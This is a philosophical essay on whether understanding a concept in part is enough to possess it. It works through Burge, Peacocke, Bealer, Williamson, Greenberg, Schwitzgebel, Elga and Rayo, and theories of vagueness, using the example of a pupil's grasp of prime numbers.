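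Deference, or relying on other speakers to fix what one's word means, is not enough for having a concept. Burge himself mentioned a speaker who thinks "orangutan" names a fruit drink. If he says he had orangutan for breakfast, nobody would conclude that he believes he drank an ape, however readily he accepts correction. Mrs T would presumably have accepted correction about what an assassination is, yet nearly everyone Stich asked denied that she believed McKinley was assassinated. So a speaker must know something about what a word stands for before other people's knowledge can make up the rest, but Burge gave no general rule for how much.

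*Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* (2012) disputes Burge's claim that someone with a partial understanding expresses the standard concept because he is willing to defer. One reason for doubt is that people can defer about a concept they don't yet have. A diner who points at an unfamiliar word on the menu and says "I'll have that, whatever it is" defers to the kitchen about what the word means, and may not know whether she has ordered a fish or a pudding. The pupil understands much more than the diner, because she knows that "prime" describes numbers and has to do with what divides them.

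### Understanding a concept in part

Kent Bach, whom Abath quotes, complained that he had no idea what it is to understand a concept "over and above possessing it". If using a concept in thought is a way of grasping it, it seems that no one could use a concept while grasping it badly. In 1993 Burge allowed for this possibility by distinguishing, much as Shea does, between a concept and a person's conception of it. On the patient's conception, arthritis can occur in the thigh, although the concept he is thinking with does not apply to anything there.

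Abath analyses having the concept of arthritis as knowing what arthritis is, and uses this to explain the patient's state. Knowing *who*, *where* or *what* comes in degrees. Someone who can name four of the five guests at a party, for example, knows for the most part who came. Knowing *that* something is so does not seem to come in degrees, and it would be odd to say that Alice knows that Martin Scorsese directed *Taxi Driver* more than Peter does.

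The patient's knowledge of arthritis falls short in a different way, since one of his answers to the question "What is arthritis?" is false. The pupil's knowledge of primes falls short in both ways, since she has no answer about products and a wrong answer about 1. Abath could say that she knows in part what a prime number is, and more fully than she did last month. He doubts there is a general limit to how many false beliefs such a person may have. If half of what Peter believed about arthritis were false, we might deny that he knew what it was at all.

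This explains how understanding can come in degrees, but it does not establish that possession does. A child who has just heard the word and asks "What is arthritis?" is already wondering about arthritis, although she does not know what it is. If her question expresses a thought that contains the concept, she possesses ARTHRITIS before she has any of the knowledge that Abath describes.

### Three inferences for "and"

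Christopher Peacocke tied concepts to inference much more tightly in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). His accounts of particular concepts share a form: the concept F is the concept C such that, to possess C, a thinker must meet a certain condition. For conjunction, the thinker must find three kinds of transition compelling:

- from the two premises p, q to "p C q"
- from "p C q" to p
- from "p C q" to q

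Peacocke's condition for having the concept AND requires a thinker to find certain inferences compelling "primitively", meaning that she has not derived them from something else she believes. This is in addition to the requirement about form that Fodor attacked. Peacocke uses the letter C as a placeholder for the concept so that he can describe what she does without assuming that she already thinks in terms of AND.

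Together the three transitions determine which concept C is. A valid inference never leads from truth to falsehood, so the first transition requires "p C q" to be true when p and q are both true, and the other two require it to be false when either is false. This is the full truth table for "and". Suppose a learner accepts the first two transitions but is unsure about the third. Her inferences then fit two different concepts, because they leave open whether "p C q" is true when p is true and q is false. If it is false in that case, C is conjunction. If it is true, "p C q" is true exactly when p is, regardless of q.

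A possession condition for PRIME NUMBER in the same style might require a thinker to find it compelling to move from "n is greater than 1, and only 1 and n divide it" to "n is prime", and back again. The pupil could then have the concept without knowing the rule about products, because that rule is a theorem proved from the definition. Her error about 1 would mean that she lacks the concept, because she leaves out "greater than 1". Her score of 8 out of 10 would matter very little. A classmate who scored 3 might have the concept while she lacked it, if his three correct answers included the inferences that the condition requires.

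Peacocke distinguished the conditions for fully possessing a concept from the weaker conditions under which other people can correctly ascribe thoughts that contain it. Abath quotes his weaker conditions for RED. It is enough that the subject sincerely asserts some sentence containing "red" or a translation of it, has some minimal knowledge of the kind of thing the word refers to (that it is a colour word, for example), and defers to other speakers in using it. The pupil meets the corresponding conditions for "prime", so her teacher can truly say "She believes that 7 is prime" even though she does not fully possess PRIME NUMBER.

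Peacocke held that Burge's cases are mainly about words and sentences. Verdejo objects that this leaves the patient's own thinking unexplained, whereas Burge meant to describe the patient's state of mind. If the patient does believe he has arthritis, he must be thinking of the disease in some way, and it is hard to see what way that could be except the one that belongs to the concept ARTHRITIS. Peacocke seems to have accepted this later, since in work from 2008 onwards he allows that people can possess concepts they only partly grasp.

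### Intuitions that track the truth

Bealer's *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession* (1998) tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two senses of "possess". A person possesses a concept in a weak or "nominal" sense if she has beliefs, desires or other attitudes whose content includes it, as Burge's patient does with ARTHRITIS. She possesses it *determinately* if her understanding of it has no errors or gaps, and her having it does not consist merely in the way other people describe her. If the patient's possession is "indeterminate" in this sense, he understands the concept badly, but there is still a fact about whether he has it.

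Bealer analyses full understanding in terms of intuitions. For him, an intuition is an episode in which something seems true on reflection. It differs from a belief because something can still seem true to a person who knows it is false, much as one of two equal lines can still look longer after she has measured them.

Suppose someone fully understands the concept POLYGON except, perhaps, for whether triangles and rectangles are polygons. Either a polygon is any closed plane figure, or it is a closed plane figure with at least five sides. If she fully understands the concept and is thinking clearly, she will have the intuition that a triangle can be a polygon if and only if that is true of the concept she has in mind. If she only partly understands it, she may have no intuition about triangles or a mistaken one.

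Bealer avoids resting the analysis on what someone would in fact say, because what would seem true to her depends on how clever, attentive and well informed she is. He imagines a tribe whose members understand a certain sentence but fall asleep whenever anyone raises the question that would show which of two things it means. He argues that they still understand it, since drugs or surgery could keep them awake without changing what they mean. In the most extreme version, by the laws of nature, any such treatment would put them into a coma and kill them. Even then, beings in the same position could in principle think better than the tribe does.

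The final analysis therefore concerns possible reflection. A thinker collects intuitions about real and imaginary examples, looks for the theory that best fits them, tests the theory against further intuitions, and starts again with new concepts and a better mind. An answer is *stable* if at some point she reaches it and no further improvement would change it, provided that she goes on understanding the question in the same way. Full understanding is then, roughly, the kind of understanding with two properties:

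- Correctness: if reflection can settle a question stably, the answer it gives is true.
- Completeness: if a question has a true answer, reflection can reach that answer stably.

Bealer has to weaken the second property for concepts such as WATER, because nobody could discover by reflection alone that water is H2O. In those cases he requires intuitions about what sort of thing water is, and the ability to learn further truths about it without changing how one understands it. A person who cannot tell beeches from elms fails this last test, because learning more about the trees would improve her understanding of the concepts.

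The demand stays strict for mathematics, and perhaps no one can meet it. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Bealer accepts that if no possible reflection could settle such a question, people do not completely understand the concept SET. He writes that their understanding is perhaps "always dancing around a cloud of relevant concepts".

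The pupil already possesses PRIME NUMBER in the weak sense, both aloud and in writing. Whether she fully understands it depends on what she could work out with unlimited reflection. The five questions she missed aloud need not count against her if she missed them because she could not keep the numbers in mind. The line about products that she left blank need not count either if she could eventually work out the answer. Her error about 1 is harder to assess. She might notice that if 1 is prime, numbers no longer have a unique factorization into primes, since 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. She might then decide that 1 was never prime, or she might keep it as a prime and add "except for 1" to the unique factorization theorem, as some mathematicians used to do.

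Bealer believes that his two properties, completeness and correctness, promise a solution to Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. Completeness means that someone who understands the question "What is 1000 + 2?", and who is thinking well enough, must have intuitions that bear on it. Correctness means that those intuitions will lead to the right answer. The same reasoning suggests that a person who meant quus would find on reflection that 68 quus 57 is 5. The difference between meaning plus and meaning quus would lie in what each person could come to find true in better conditions, regardless of their actual mistakes and short lives.

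This is a better candidate than a list of past sums or a set of actual dispositions. It will not convince the sceptic, though, because Bealer assumes from the start that people determinately understand one proposition and not another. In his story about the tribe, he simply asks us to agree that there is a definite fact about what the sentence means. His analysis also counts a later answer only if the thinker still understands the question in the same way. When the pupil decides that 1 is not prime, she may have discovered what she meant all along or moved to a new concept, and the sceptic was asking what could make either description correct.

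### Experts who reject the obvious

Peacocke and others who explain concepts by inference need at least one inference that everyone who has a given concept must accept. Timothy Williamson argued that there are no such inferences. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he described two people who reject "Every vixen is a vixen", a sentence that seems impossible to reject.

Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes that there are no foxes, and so no vixens (female foxes). He concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

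Stephen believes in foxes but worries about vagueness. Some of the ancestors of today's foxes were borderline cases, and he holds that a sentence calling such an animal a vixen is neither true nor false. In the logic he favours, truth counts as 1, falsity as 0 and the middle status as ½. "If A then B" takes the value of B or of "not A", whichever is higher. When A and B are both "this is a vixen", said of a borderline animal, the result is ½. A general statement is only as good as its worst instance, so "Every vixen is a vixen" gets ½ as well, and Stephen does not accept it. (By the rule that Field used for Newton's "mass" the sentence would be true, because it is true wherever one draws the line around the vixens.)

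Peter and Stephen grew up speaking English and talk about animals much as their neighbours do. Other philosophers argue with them about logic and see no need to teach them what "every" and "vixen" mean. Williamson therefore concluded that they understand the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen" and have the concepts it expresses. One can make the same argument against any inference proposed as essential, by finding a theorist with an intelligible reason to reject it.

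Some of these theorists are real, such as the logician Vann McGee, who argued in 1985 against modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and A to B. His example was the 1980 American presidential election, in which two Republicans were running, Ronald Reagan and John Anderson, with Anderson far behind. Before the election, people had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, since the likely winner in that case was the Democrat, Jimmy Carter. McGee may have been wrong about the rule, but nobody thinks he did not know what "if" means.

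There is a similar case for AND. Suppose a cautious reasoner accepts a statement only if it is at least 99% probable. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, she accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. She also accepts that the first ten will all lose, which is exactly 99% probable. But the probability that the first eleven will all lose is 98.9%, so she does not accept that, even though she accepts that the first ten will lose and that the eleventh will lose. She refuses a transition of the first kind on Peacocke's list, yet she evidently understands "and".

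Peacocke's defenders can reply that such people still feel inclined to make the inference but override that inclination for the sake of a theory. Bealer could say something similar, since on his account "Every vixen is a vixen" may still seem true to Stephen after he stops believing it. Williamson answered, in effect, that the inclination could fade after years of practising a different logic, and that there is no reason to think their understanding would fade too.

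Peter and Stephen each reject very little, and everything else they do with "every" and "vixen" gives us reason to say that they understand. Williamson's argument shows that missing two inferences out of ten does not by itself deprive the pupil of PRIME NUMBER, whichever two they are. It does not show that someone who misses all ten could have the concept, since each inference may be dispensable even if they are not all dispensable together. Unlike Williamson's experts, the pupil has no theory to explain her mistake, so the case that she understands has to rest on what she gets right.

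### Reporting a thought one would not have

Williamson had used the simpler example of "Boche", an abusive word for a German, in an earlier paper, "Understanding and Inference". Michael Dummett had suggested that people who use the word accept two inferences, from "x is German" to "x is a Boche" and from "x is a Boche" to "x is cruel". Paul Boghossian added that a person has the concept BOCHE only if she is willing to make both inferences. Williamson pointed out that neither he nor Boghossian is willing to make them, although both know what the word means, which is why it offends them.

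McCullagh's *How to Use a Concept You Reject* (2011) sets out the argument in steps. Some people who reject the two inferences understand statements that contain "Boche", and if they do, they can have thoughts that contain BOCHE. Anyone who can have such thoughts possesses the concept, so some people who reject the inferences possess it.

McCullagh accepts the argument and asks which thoughts it is about. When someone who despises the word hears Gerald use it of his neighbour Klaus, she thinks that Gerald said that Klaus is a Boche. She does not think that Klaus is a Boche, or that he is *not* one, because even that would be a way of joining in. McCullagh distinguishes her use of the concept, to specify what somebody else thinks or says, from a direct use, in which a thinker applies the concept to the world herself. Williamson's example shows that one can report Gerald without accepting the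 inferences, but not that one can call someone a Boche, even silently, without accepting them.

One objection is that the two kinds of use cannot be kept separate. "Gerald said that Klaus is a Boche" and "What Gerald said is true" together entail that Klaus is a Boche, so it seems that anyone who can think the premises can also think the conclusion. McCullagh replies that a person who rejects the concept will reject the second premise and so will not draw the conclusion. McCullagh can also keep Evans's generality constraint, because it covers simple thoughts of the form "a is F", not thoughts about what other people think.

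His distinction supports a weaker version of Boghossian's claim about BOCHE, but it does not help with the vixen cases. Stephen uses the concept directly when he looks at an animal in the garden and thinks that it is a vixen; he is not merely reporting what others say about vixens. Peter also uses it directly when he thinks that there are no vixens. If they understand what they are saying, direct use does not depend on accepting "Every vixen is a vixen" either.

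McCullagh concludes that we should stop treating possession of a concept as all or nothing. On his view, a beginner might be able to think "My teacher says that 91 is not prime" before she can think for herself that 91 is not prime. Both thoughts contain the concept PRIME NUMBER, so if possession is the ability to have thoughts that contain it, she already possesses it. McCullagh compares her position to knowing what water-skiing is without being able to do it. There may still be a definite answer about whether she is capable of each kind of use.

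### A dilemma for possession conditions

The disagreement between Burge and Peacocke leaves a problem for anyone who thinks a concept's possession condition makes it the concept it is. Verdejo and de Donato Rodríguez present the problem as a dilemma in *Partial Understanding and Concept Possession* (2014). If people who only partly understand a concept can meet its possession condition, the condition does not single out that concept. If they cannot meet it, the theory covers too few cases to be a general account of concepts.

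The pupil illustrates the dilemma. If we require only that she infer "n is not prime" whenever some number between 1 and n divides n, she meets the condition. But so would someone thinking with PRIME NUMBER OR 1, so the condition doesn't separate the two concepts. If we also require her to refuse to count 1 as prime, we rule out PRIME NUMBER OR 1, but we rule her out too. Verdejo gives the everyday example of SOFA. If we require only that someone know that sofas are for sitting on and have an upholstered back and seat, the condition would not separate SOFA from ARMCHAIR, because armchairs also fit that description.

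Accepting the second half of the dilemma means saying that most people do not fully possess most concepts, which Verdejo thinks goes too far. Many adults do not know that sponges are animals, but it is hard to believe that they lack the concept ANIMAL. Requiring expert knowledge is not enough either. John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, knew more about atoms than anyone else alive at the time, but he misunderstood ATOM, believing that atoms are indivisible.

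Peacocke suggested that, for natural kinds, a person might have the concept FLOWER if she knows that something is a flower just when it belongs to the same botanical kind as the roses and daisies she can recognise, even if she does not know which other plants qualify. Verdejo replies that this condition is too easy to meet. When a student sees pictures of frogs for the first time and her teacher tells her that they are amphibians, she knows that anything of the same kind as those frogs is an amphibian, but she has hardly begun to learn what an amphibian is.

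The more promising response is to accept that partial understanding is enough and let something else settle which concept the person has. Burge thinks the community partly settles this. But theorists still face what Verdejo calls the determination challenge, which includes saying how wrong a person can be and still possess the concept. Verdejo thinks someone may yet meet it. Until then, a theorist who says the pupil has PRIME NUMBER despite her mistake about 1 has no principled way to decide whether a classmate who makes four such mistakes also has it.

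### Concepts that nobody has mastered

Burge's patient can rely on doctors who know what arthritis is. Greenberg (2007) argues in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that people can have thoughts containing a concept even when nobody fully grasps it, and he calls deference "a red herring".

His best-known example is Isaac Newton, who reasoned successfully about limits when he developed the calculus but could not explain clearly what a limit is. Karl Weierstrass gave a satisfactory definition only in the nineteenth century. On his definition, f(x) has the limit L as x approaches a if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to a. Nobody in Newton's time understood this, so he could not defer to someone who did.

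Peacocke discussed the same example but concluded that Newton did grasp the concept of a limit. In his view, Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both had an *implicit conception* of a limit, a body of information that guided their reasoning although they could not put it into words. He thought this information explained why they so often got things right, and that it would have allowed them to recognise Weierstrass's definition as correct.

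The two accounts differ over what Newton's confusion shows. Greenberg points out that Newton was a highly sophisticated thinker who knew how much depended on this concept, yet his best attempts to explain it were still confused. Peacocke can answer that people are often bad at explaining what they do well, such as tying a shoelace. Dalton is a harder case for him. If some hidden information guided Dalton's reasoning about atoms, it apparently included the false claim that they cannot be divided. Peacocke allows that implicit conceptions may contain errors, so this information could still count as one, but it would not be a complete grasp of the concept.

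Greenberg has other examples in which deference seems to play no part. Before most judges had heard of economic theory, a judge might have reasoned that a shipowner should spend £100 on a precaution that removes a 1 in 100 chance of losing £20,000. We would naturally say that he was thinking about expected utility, although he had never heard the term and had no expert in mind. People in pre-scientific societies presumably thought of some things as gold without being disposed to ask whether two samples had the same underlying nature.

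The conditional is the most striking case involving inference. Logicians define the "material" conditional "if P then Q" as false exactly when P is true and Q is false. Greenberg cites experiments by the psychologist Peter Wason which suggest that most people have no general disposition to reason in line with this definition. In a typical experiment, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and must test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They need to turn over the A and the 7, but most leave the 7, although a vowel on its back would break the rule. They do much better when the rule says that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. In a 1982 study by Richard Griggs and James Cox, about three quarters of the students solved a version like this, while hardly any solved the abstract one.

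So partial competence that depends on the setting is normal even for a concept as basic as the conditional. Greenberg observes that we say the people who leave the 7 have made a mistake about the conditional, not that they are thinking with some other concept. If he is right, the pupil's better performance on paper does not show that she has PRIME NUMBER in one setting and lacks it in the other. But the example is open to dispute, because many philosophers and psychologists doubt that the ordinary "if" expresses the material conditional.

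Greenberg bases his examples on how we ordinarily describe people's thoughts, and Stich's example of the quiz show producers shows how easily those descriptions change with the occasion. A critic can grant that we would describe the judge as thinking about expected utility but insist that this is only a convenient way of talking. Greenberg replies that critics have little reason to reinterpret the examples unless they hope to explain every genuine case by deference. He argues that this hope is misplaced, because leading theories of content cannot explain partial understanding even in people who do defer. If he is right, Burge's patient and the judge need the same explanation, and it cannot rely on deference to someone who has mastered the concept.

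### How little is enough

Burge, Williamson and Greenberg could say that the pupil has PRIME NUMBER. So could Bealer, if "has" is meant in its weak sense. They can give a definite yes because they make possessing a concept depend less on drawing its inferences. On their views, her 8 out of 10 measures how well she understands the concept she has, and her 5 out of 10 how well she can use it without paper. Fodor, who held that possession doesn't depend on drawing inferences at all, could say the same. Peacocke in 1992 made possession depend closely on them, so he had to give a stricter answer about full possession and add a second set of conditions for what her teacher may say about her.

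But requiring less than full mastery still leaves some cases undecided. In a row of classmates who all use the word "prime" and accept correction, suppose the first scores 8 and the last scores 0, knowing only that "prime" is something teachers say in mathematics lessons. The last is not much better off than the man who thinks an orangutan is a fruit drink, and Burge would presumably not credit him with PRIME NUMBER. Somewhere in the row Burge's answer has to change from yes to no, and the same is true for anyone else who requires a minimum of knowledge without saying what the minimum is. Such a view makes many partial understanders clear cases of possession, which a theory that demands full mastery does not, but it leaves doubt about the classmates near the end of the row, who know a little about primes and can hardly reason with the concept.

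## 2001 to 2025: degrees, contexts and in-between cases

Anyone who thinks that having the concept PRIME NUMBER requires a minimum of knowledge can keep looking for the first pupil in the row who lacks the concept. Since 2001, several philosophers and cognitive scientists have instead tried to describe the pupils in the middle in terms other than simply having or lacking it.

### In-between believing

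Schwitzgebel (2001), in *In-Between Believing*, argued that it is often not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that she doesn't. His best-known example comes from a later paper, *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). Juliet has studied the research on race and intelligence, is convinced that the races are equally intelligent, and defends this view sincerely and often. But most of her unguarded reactions are racist. When she helps choose an office manager, the black applicants don't strike her as the brightest, even if they are. Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent.

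Schwitzgebel explains in-between cases like Juliet's with a dispositional account of belief, which he developed in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* and still defended in 2026. People associate each belief with a cluster of dispositions to speak, act, feel and reason in certain ways, and having the belief means fitting its cluster closely enough. Juliet fits part of the cluster for believing in equality. Once someone has said which part, there is nothing more to find out about whether she believes it. Schwitzgebel considers the ordinary notion of belief a bit confused and offers his account as an improvement, so he does not need every speaker to agree with him about Juliet.

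Nothing in the case suggests that Juliet lacks the concept INTELLIGENCE. She uses it competently in arguments and, even if unfairly, on the hiring committee. So people can be in between believing and not believing something while clearly having all the concepts involved. A separate argument is needed to show that they can be in between having a concept and lacking it.

One could try to supply that argument by describing a cluster of dispositions associated with having PRIME NUMBER. Someone who has the concept tends to look for small divisors when she wonders about 91, to object when a friend calls 10 prime, and to infer that 35 is not prime when she notices that 5 divides it. The pupil who scores 8 in writing and 5 aloud has many of these dispositions but not all of them. So perhaps it is not quite right to say either that she has PRIME NUMBER or that she lacks it.

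If it is not quite right to say that she has the concept PRIME NUMBER, it is also not quite right to say that she believes that 7 is prime, because nobody can believe that without having the concept. But she says that 7 is prime without hesitation, relies on it in her homework and would be astonished to find a number between 1 and 7 that divides it. By Schwitzgebel's standard, she seems to have this belief.

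One can accept the consequence, as Dennett does when he says the child only partly believes her father is a doctor. Or one can argue in the other direction that, because the pupil clearly believes 7 is prime, she clearly has PRIME NUMBER despite her mistakes. Only people without any clear beliefs about primes, such as the classmates near the end of the row, could then be in between. The second option seems better for the pupil, because her failure to draw some inferences about products is a poor reason to doubt that she believes 7 is prime.

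### Using a concept away from its stimulus

Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, gave an account of concepts on which a thinker's abilities can be more or less conceptual along two dimensions. One is how freely she can recombine a representation with others, which is also the subject of Evans's generality constraint. The other is *stimulus-independence*, or how far she can use the representation when nothing in front of her prompts it. A bird that represents hawks only when it sees one, and then dives for cover, has little stimulus-independence. An ape that chooses a stick and carries it to a termite nest out of sight has more, because it has to represent termites before it can see any.

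The pupil does well on both dimensions. She can ask of any number whether it is prime, aloud or in writing, even on the bus with no worksheet in front of her. She struggles to work out the answers, an ability that neither dimension measures directly. Some of the market children in Kolkata could work out change for a buyer but not subtract on a test. They may be closer to the bird, although their "stimulus" was a whole social situation.

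With two dimensions, one cannot always say who has more of a concept. Suppose Ana can combine PRIME NUMBER with any number up to 1,000, but only when a worksheet raises the question. Ben thinks about primes unprompted, but only about numbers below 10. Ana is ahead on recombination and Ben on stimulus-independence. Field's pre-Newtonian "heavier" had the same structure, with mass and weight as its two dimensions. To rank Ana and Ben overall, one would have to decide how to weigh recombination against stimulus-independence, and it is hard to see what could make one weighting correct.

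Jake Quilty-Dunn denies that having a concept requires stimulus-independence. Following Fodor, he takes concepts to be a kind of representation that in principle requires no particular mental abilities. He cites experimental evidence that the representations people use to keep track of objects they see already have the structure of conceptual thought, and that they develop before a creature can use them in inference. If he is right, Camp's dimensions measure how well a creature can use its concepts, and a creature low on both may still have them. Someone who identifies concepts with abilities has less reason to accept this, so the dispute depends on what concepts are.

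### Available for one task and not for another

Neither Schwitzgebel's nor Camp's account explains why the same pupil does better on paper. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) offers a way to describe such differences. It starts with telephone directories in the early 1980s. A directory sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same information, but computer hackers prized the second kind because it let them quickly find out whose number they had. With a directory sorted by name, they would have had to read through hundreds of pages.

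Human memory can work in the same way. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but if asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't recall it. A simple yes or no is therefore not a useful answer to whether he believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, since yes would imply that he can answer both questions and no would imply that he can answer neither.

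Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an *access table*. Each row lists a kind of situation and the information that the person can immediately use in it. Part of a table for the pupil might look like this:

| Situation | Information she can use at once |
|---|---|
| A written question about whether 51 is prime | 3 divides 51, so 51 is not prime |
| The same question aloud, without paper | None that settles it |
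| Someone says aloud that 3 divides 51 | 51 is not prime |

The table is more informative than saying that she half knows that 51 is not prime. Elga and Rayo make a similar point with a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but, when working with a police artist, confidently produces a sketch of a fat man without a beard. It would be wrong to call the witness uncertain, because she shows no doubt on either occasion. She could be said to believe both things, but that description would be incomplete because it would also be true of a second witness who picks out beardless men and helps to sketch bearded ones.

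They also reject the suggestion that her belief simply changes with each task. Even when she is thinking about something else, something about her already explains what she would do at a line-up and what she would do with the artist. An account of her mind has to include it.

The tables make the facts relative to the thinker's situation, whereas Stich made the truth of "she believes it" relative to the speaker's situation. Even so, differences in access can explain the pupil's two scores without implying that she has PRIME NUMBER in written work and lacks it in oral work. Jack clearly has every concept he needs for both questions, and he groans at "What is the name of the person in 23-H?" because he understands it. The pupil likewise understands the spoken question about 51 and starts looking for divisors. Possession would be relative to a setting only if there were a setting in which she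 could not think about primes at all.

It is also unclear how many settings there are. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to capture as much of a person's behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a systematic description and not a list of everything she might do. For the pupil, one row for writing and one for speech might be a good compromise, or it might be better to separate small numbers from large ones. Elga and Rayo leave open whether one table is objectively correct or theorists should just choose the most useful one. If theorists choose, facts relative to a setting would also depend on how a theorist divides up the settings.

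Mathematics raises a further difficulty because many philosophers treat a piece of information as a way of ruling out possibilities. "It is raining", for example, rules out the possibility that it is dry. A truth of arithmetic could not have been false, so it rules out nothing and, on this approach, is trivially part of every body of information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that fragmentation alone therefore cannot explain why people miss such truths. His example is a bad chess player who takes both the rules and the position into account and still chooses the worse move. The player had no relevant information stored in a separate part of his mind. The same is true of the pupil when she leaves the line about products blank.

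Elga and Rayo say that access tables are compatible with describing information more finely. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they develop a theory in which further batches of obvious logical information become available as a person's attention shifts. Schwarz considers models of this kind more promising than those that credit people with belief in impossible situations, but still a crude simplification.

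*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, based on how people process the representations they have. This second approach seems to fit the pupil's oral score better. To test 91 in her head, she must try 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn and remember the results, whereas on paper she can write them down. If her oral score rose from 5 to 8 as soon as she could take notes, she would have had the same knowledge of primes all along but too little working memory to use it.

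### Pass marks

As a rule of thumb, Elga and Rayo suggest ascribing a belief to someone when her table predicts "a sufficient portion" of the dispositions that go with it, rather than whenever she can use it in at least one row. Schwitzgebel's "closely enough" has the same role. Neither phrase comes with a number, so both accounts raise the question of what to say about people who might or might not have enough of the dispositions.

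Theories of vagueness address such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A boy may be a relative borderline case of "obese" if a glance can't settle whether he is obese but calculating his body mass index can. He is an absolute borderline case only if no method could settle it. The pupil is at least a relative borderline case, since further tests might settle the matter.

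Suppose, however, that her teacher has run every test there is. Suppose also that the ten inferences are the right ones to count, and that the correct use of "has the concept" permits any pass mark from 6 to 9 without favouring one. Three theories then describe the pupil differently:

| Theory | In writing (8 out of 10) | Aloud (5 out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervaluation | no yes-or-no answer | no |
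| Epistemicism | yes or no, but nobody can know which | no |
| Degree theory | has it to degree 0.8 | has it to degree 0.5 |

Field applied supervaluation to Newton's "mass" using two quantities, and here the permitted pass marks take their place. A sentence is true if it is true at every permitted mark, false if it is false at every one, and otherwise neither. The pupil's written score passes if the pass mark is 6, 7 or 8 but fails if it is 9, so "She has the concept in writing" is neither true nor false. Her oral score fails at all four marks, so "She has it aloud" is false.

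The same rule makes some statements about the undecided case true. "If she has the concept, so does the boy who scored 9" and "Either she has it or she doesn't" are both true at every mark. More strangely, so is "There is a lowest score that is enough", although no particular score is the lowest that is enough at every mark.

Epistemicists hold that a vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can find, so one of the four marks is correct here. Williamson, who described the experts on vixens, is the best-known defender of this view. He argues that usage fixes a word's boundary in a way too complicated to trace, and that slightly different usage would have put the boundary elsewhere. Even a teacher who guessed the right mark would be right by luck. If she thought all four marks equally likely, she would be 75% confident that the pupil has the concept in writing. That figure measures her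 confidence, not how much of the concept the pupil has.

On Fodor's view, the teacher might fail to discover something about the pupil's mind, whereas for an epistemicist she could know everything about the pupil's mind and still not know whether "has the concept" applies to it. The epistemicist can point to a great deal of usage that might fix a boundary for "heap" and "bald". It is less plausible that anyone's use of "has the concept PRIME NUMBER" has fixed how many of ten inferences a pupil must draw to have it.

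A degree theorist can read the two scores as degrees of truth. On the usual rules, "and" takes the lower of two values and "or" the higher. "She has the concept in writing and aloud" is then true to degree 0.5. So is "She has it aloud or she doesn't", because each half has the value 0.5, whereas on supervaluation that sentence is simply true. The theories also differ over the oral score. It falls below every permitted pass mark, so on supervaluation she lacks the concept aloud, but on the degree theory she half has it. The degree theorist could remove this difference by giving every score below 6 the value 0, but then the degrees would no longer be the scores, and the theorist would have to explain how to convert one into the other.

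All three descriptions depend on the range from 6 to 9. If a pass mark of 5 were also permitted, the pupil would pass aloud at that mark and fail at the other four, and supervaluation would leave the oral case undecided too. The boundary between clear and unclear cases seems as unclear as the one between yes and no. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that a middle zone between true and false just creates new lines to draw.

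The teacher cannot solve the problem by announcing that 7 is enough. According to the entry, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen simply by deciding to. People judge such precise meanings by how simple and useful they are and how well they preserve clear cases. A pass mark of 7 might be a sensible rule for the school report, but setting it would not establish who has the concept.

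### Weighting the inferences

Some inferences seem to matter more than others, which a simple count ignores. Someone who is told that 5 divides 35 but cannot see that 35 is not prime seems to have missed more than someone who does not know the rule about products. Lixandru (2025), in *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem*, defends a view of logical concepts that treats some inferences as central in this way. His example is Harry, a character philosophers invented for a puzzle about learning logic. Harry accepts the rule that universal statements imply each of their instances, and he accepts that everything is black, but he cannot tell whether it follows that a certain tower is black. Lixandru concludes that Harry does not understand the rule he accepts, because he lacks the concept ALL.

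Suppose that one of the pupil's ten inferences is central and counts for 5 points, while the other nine count for 1 each. The maximum is then 14. If the central inference is among the 8 she draws in writing, she gets 5 + 7 = 12 points. If it is not, she gets 8. Replacing the pass marks from 6 to 9 with shares from 0.6 to 0.9 gives these results:

| Inferences drawn | All weighted equally | Central one drawn | Central one missed |
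|---|---|---|---|
| 8, in writing | 0.80: undecided | 12/14, about 0.86: undecided | 8/14, about 0.57: no |
| 5, aloud | 0.50: no | 9/14, about 0.64: undecided | 5/14, about 0.36: no |

The verdicts are those of supervaluation. The written score changes from an undecided case to a clear no when the central inference is missing, and the oral score changes from a clear no to an undecided case when it is present. The oral score is then higher than a written score of 8 that lacks the central inference.

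Which column applies to the pupil's written work depends on which inference is central. If it is the step from "5 divides 35" to "35 is not prime", she has drawn it and gets 12. If it is the step from the full definition, including "greater than 1", her error about 1 counts as missing it and she gets 8. Someone who treats possession as a matter of degree still has to ask which inferences matter, which was already the hard question in stating possession conditions.

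Possession conditions are an extreme case of weighting. If the central inference counts for w points, the pupil's written score is (w + 7)/(w + 9) when she draws it and 8/(w + 9) when she misses it. With w = 5, these are the scores already given. With w = 91, they are 0.98 and 0.08. As w grows, they approach 1 and 0, and the other nine inferences hardly matter. Peacocke and Lixandru would in effect choose a very large w. Williamson would say that no inference should have so large a weight, because an expert might reject it and still understand. Someone who chooses w = 5 would need to justify that number to both sides.

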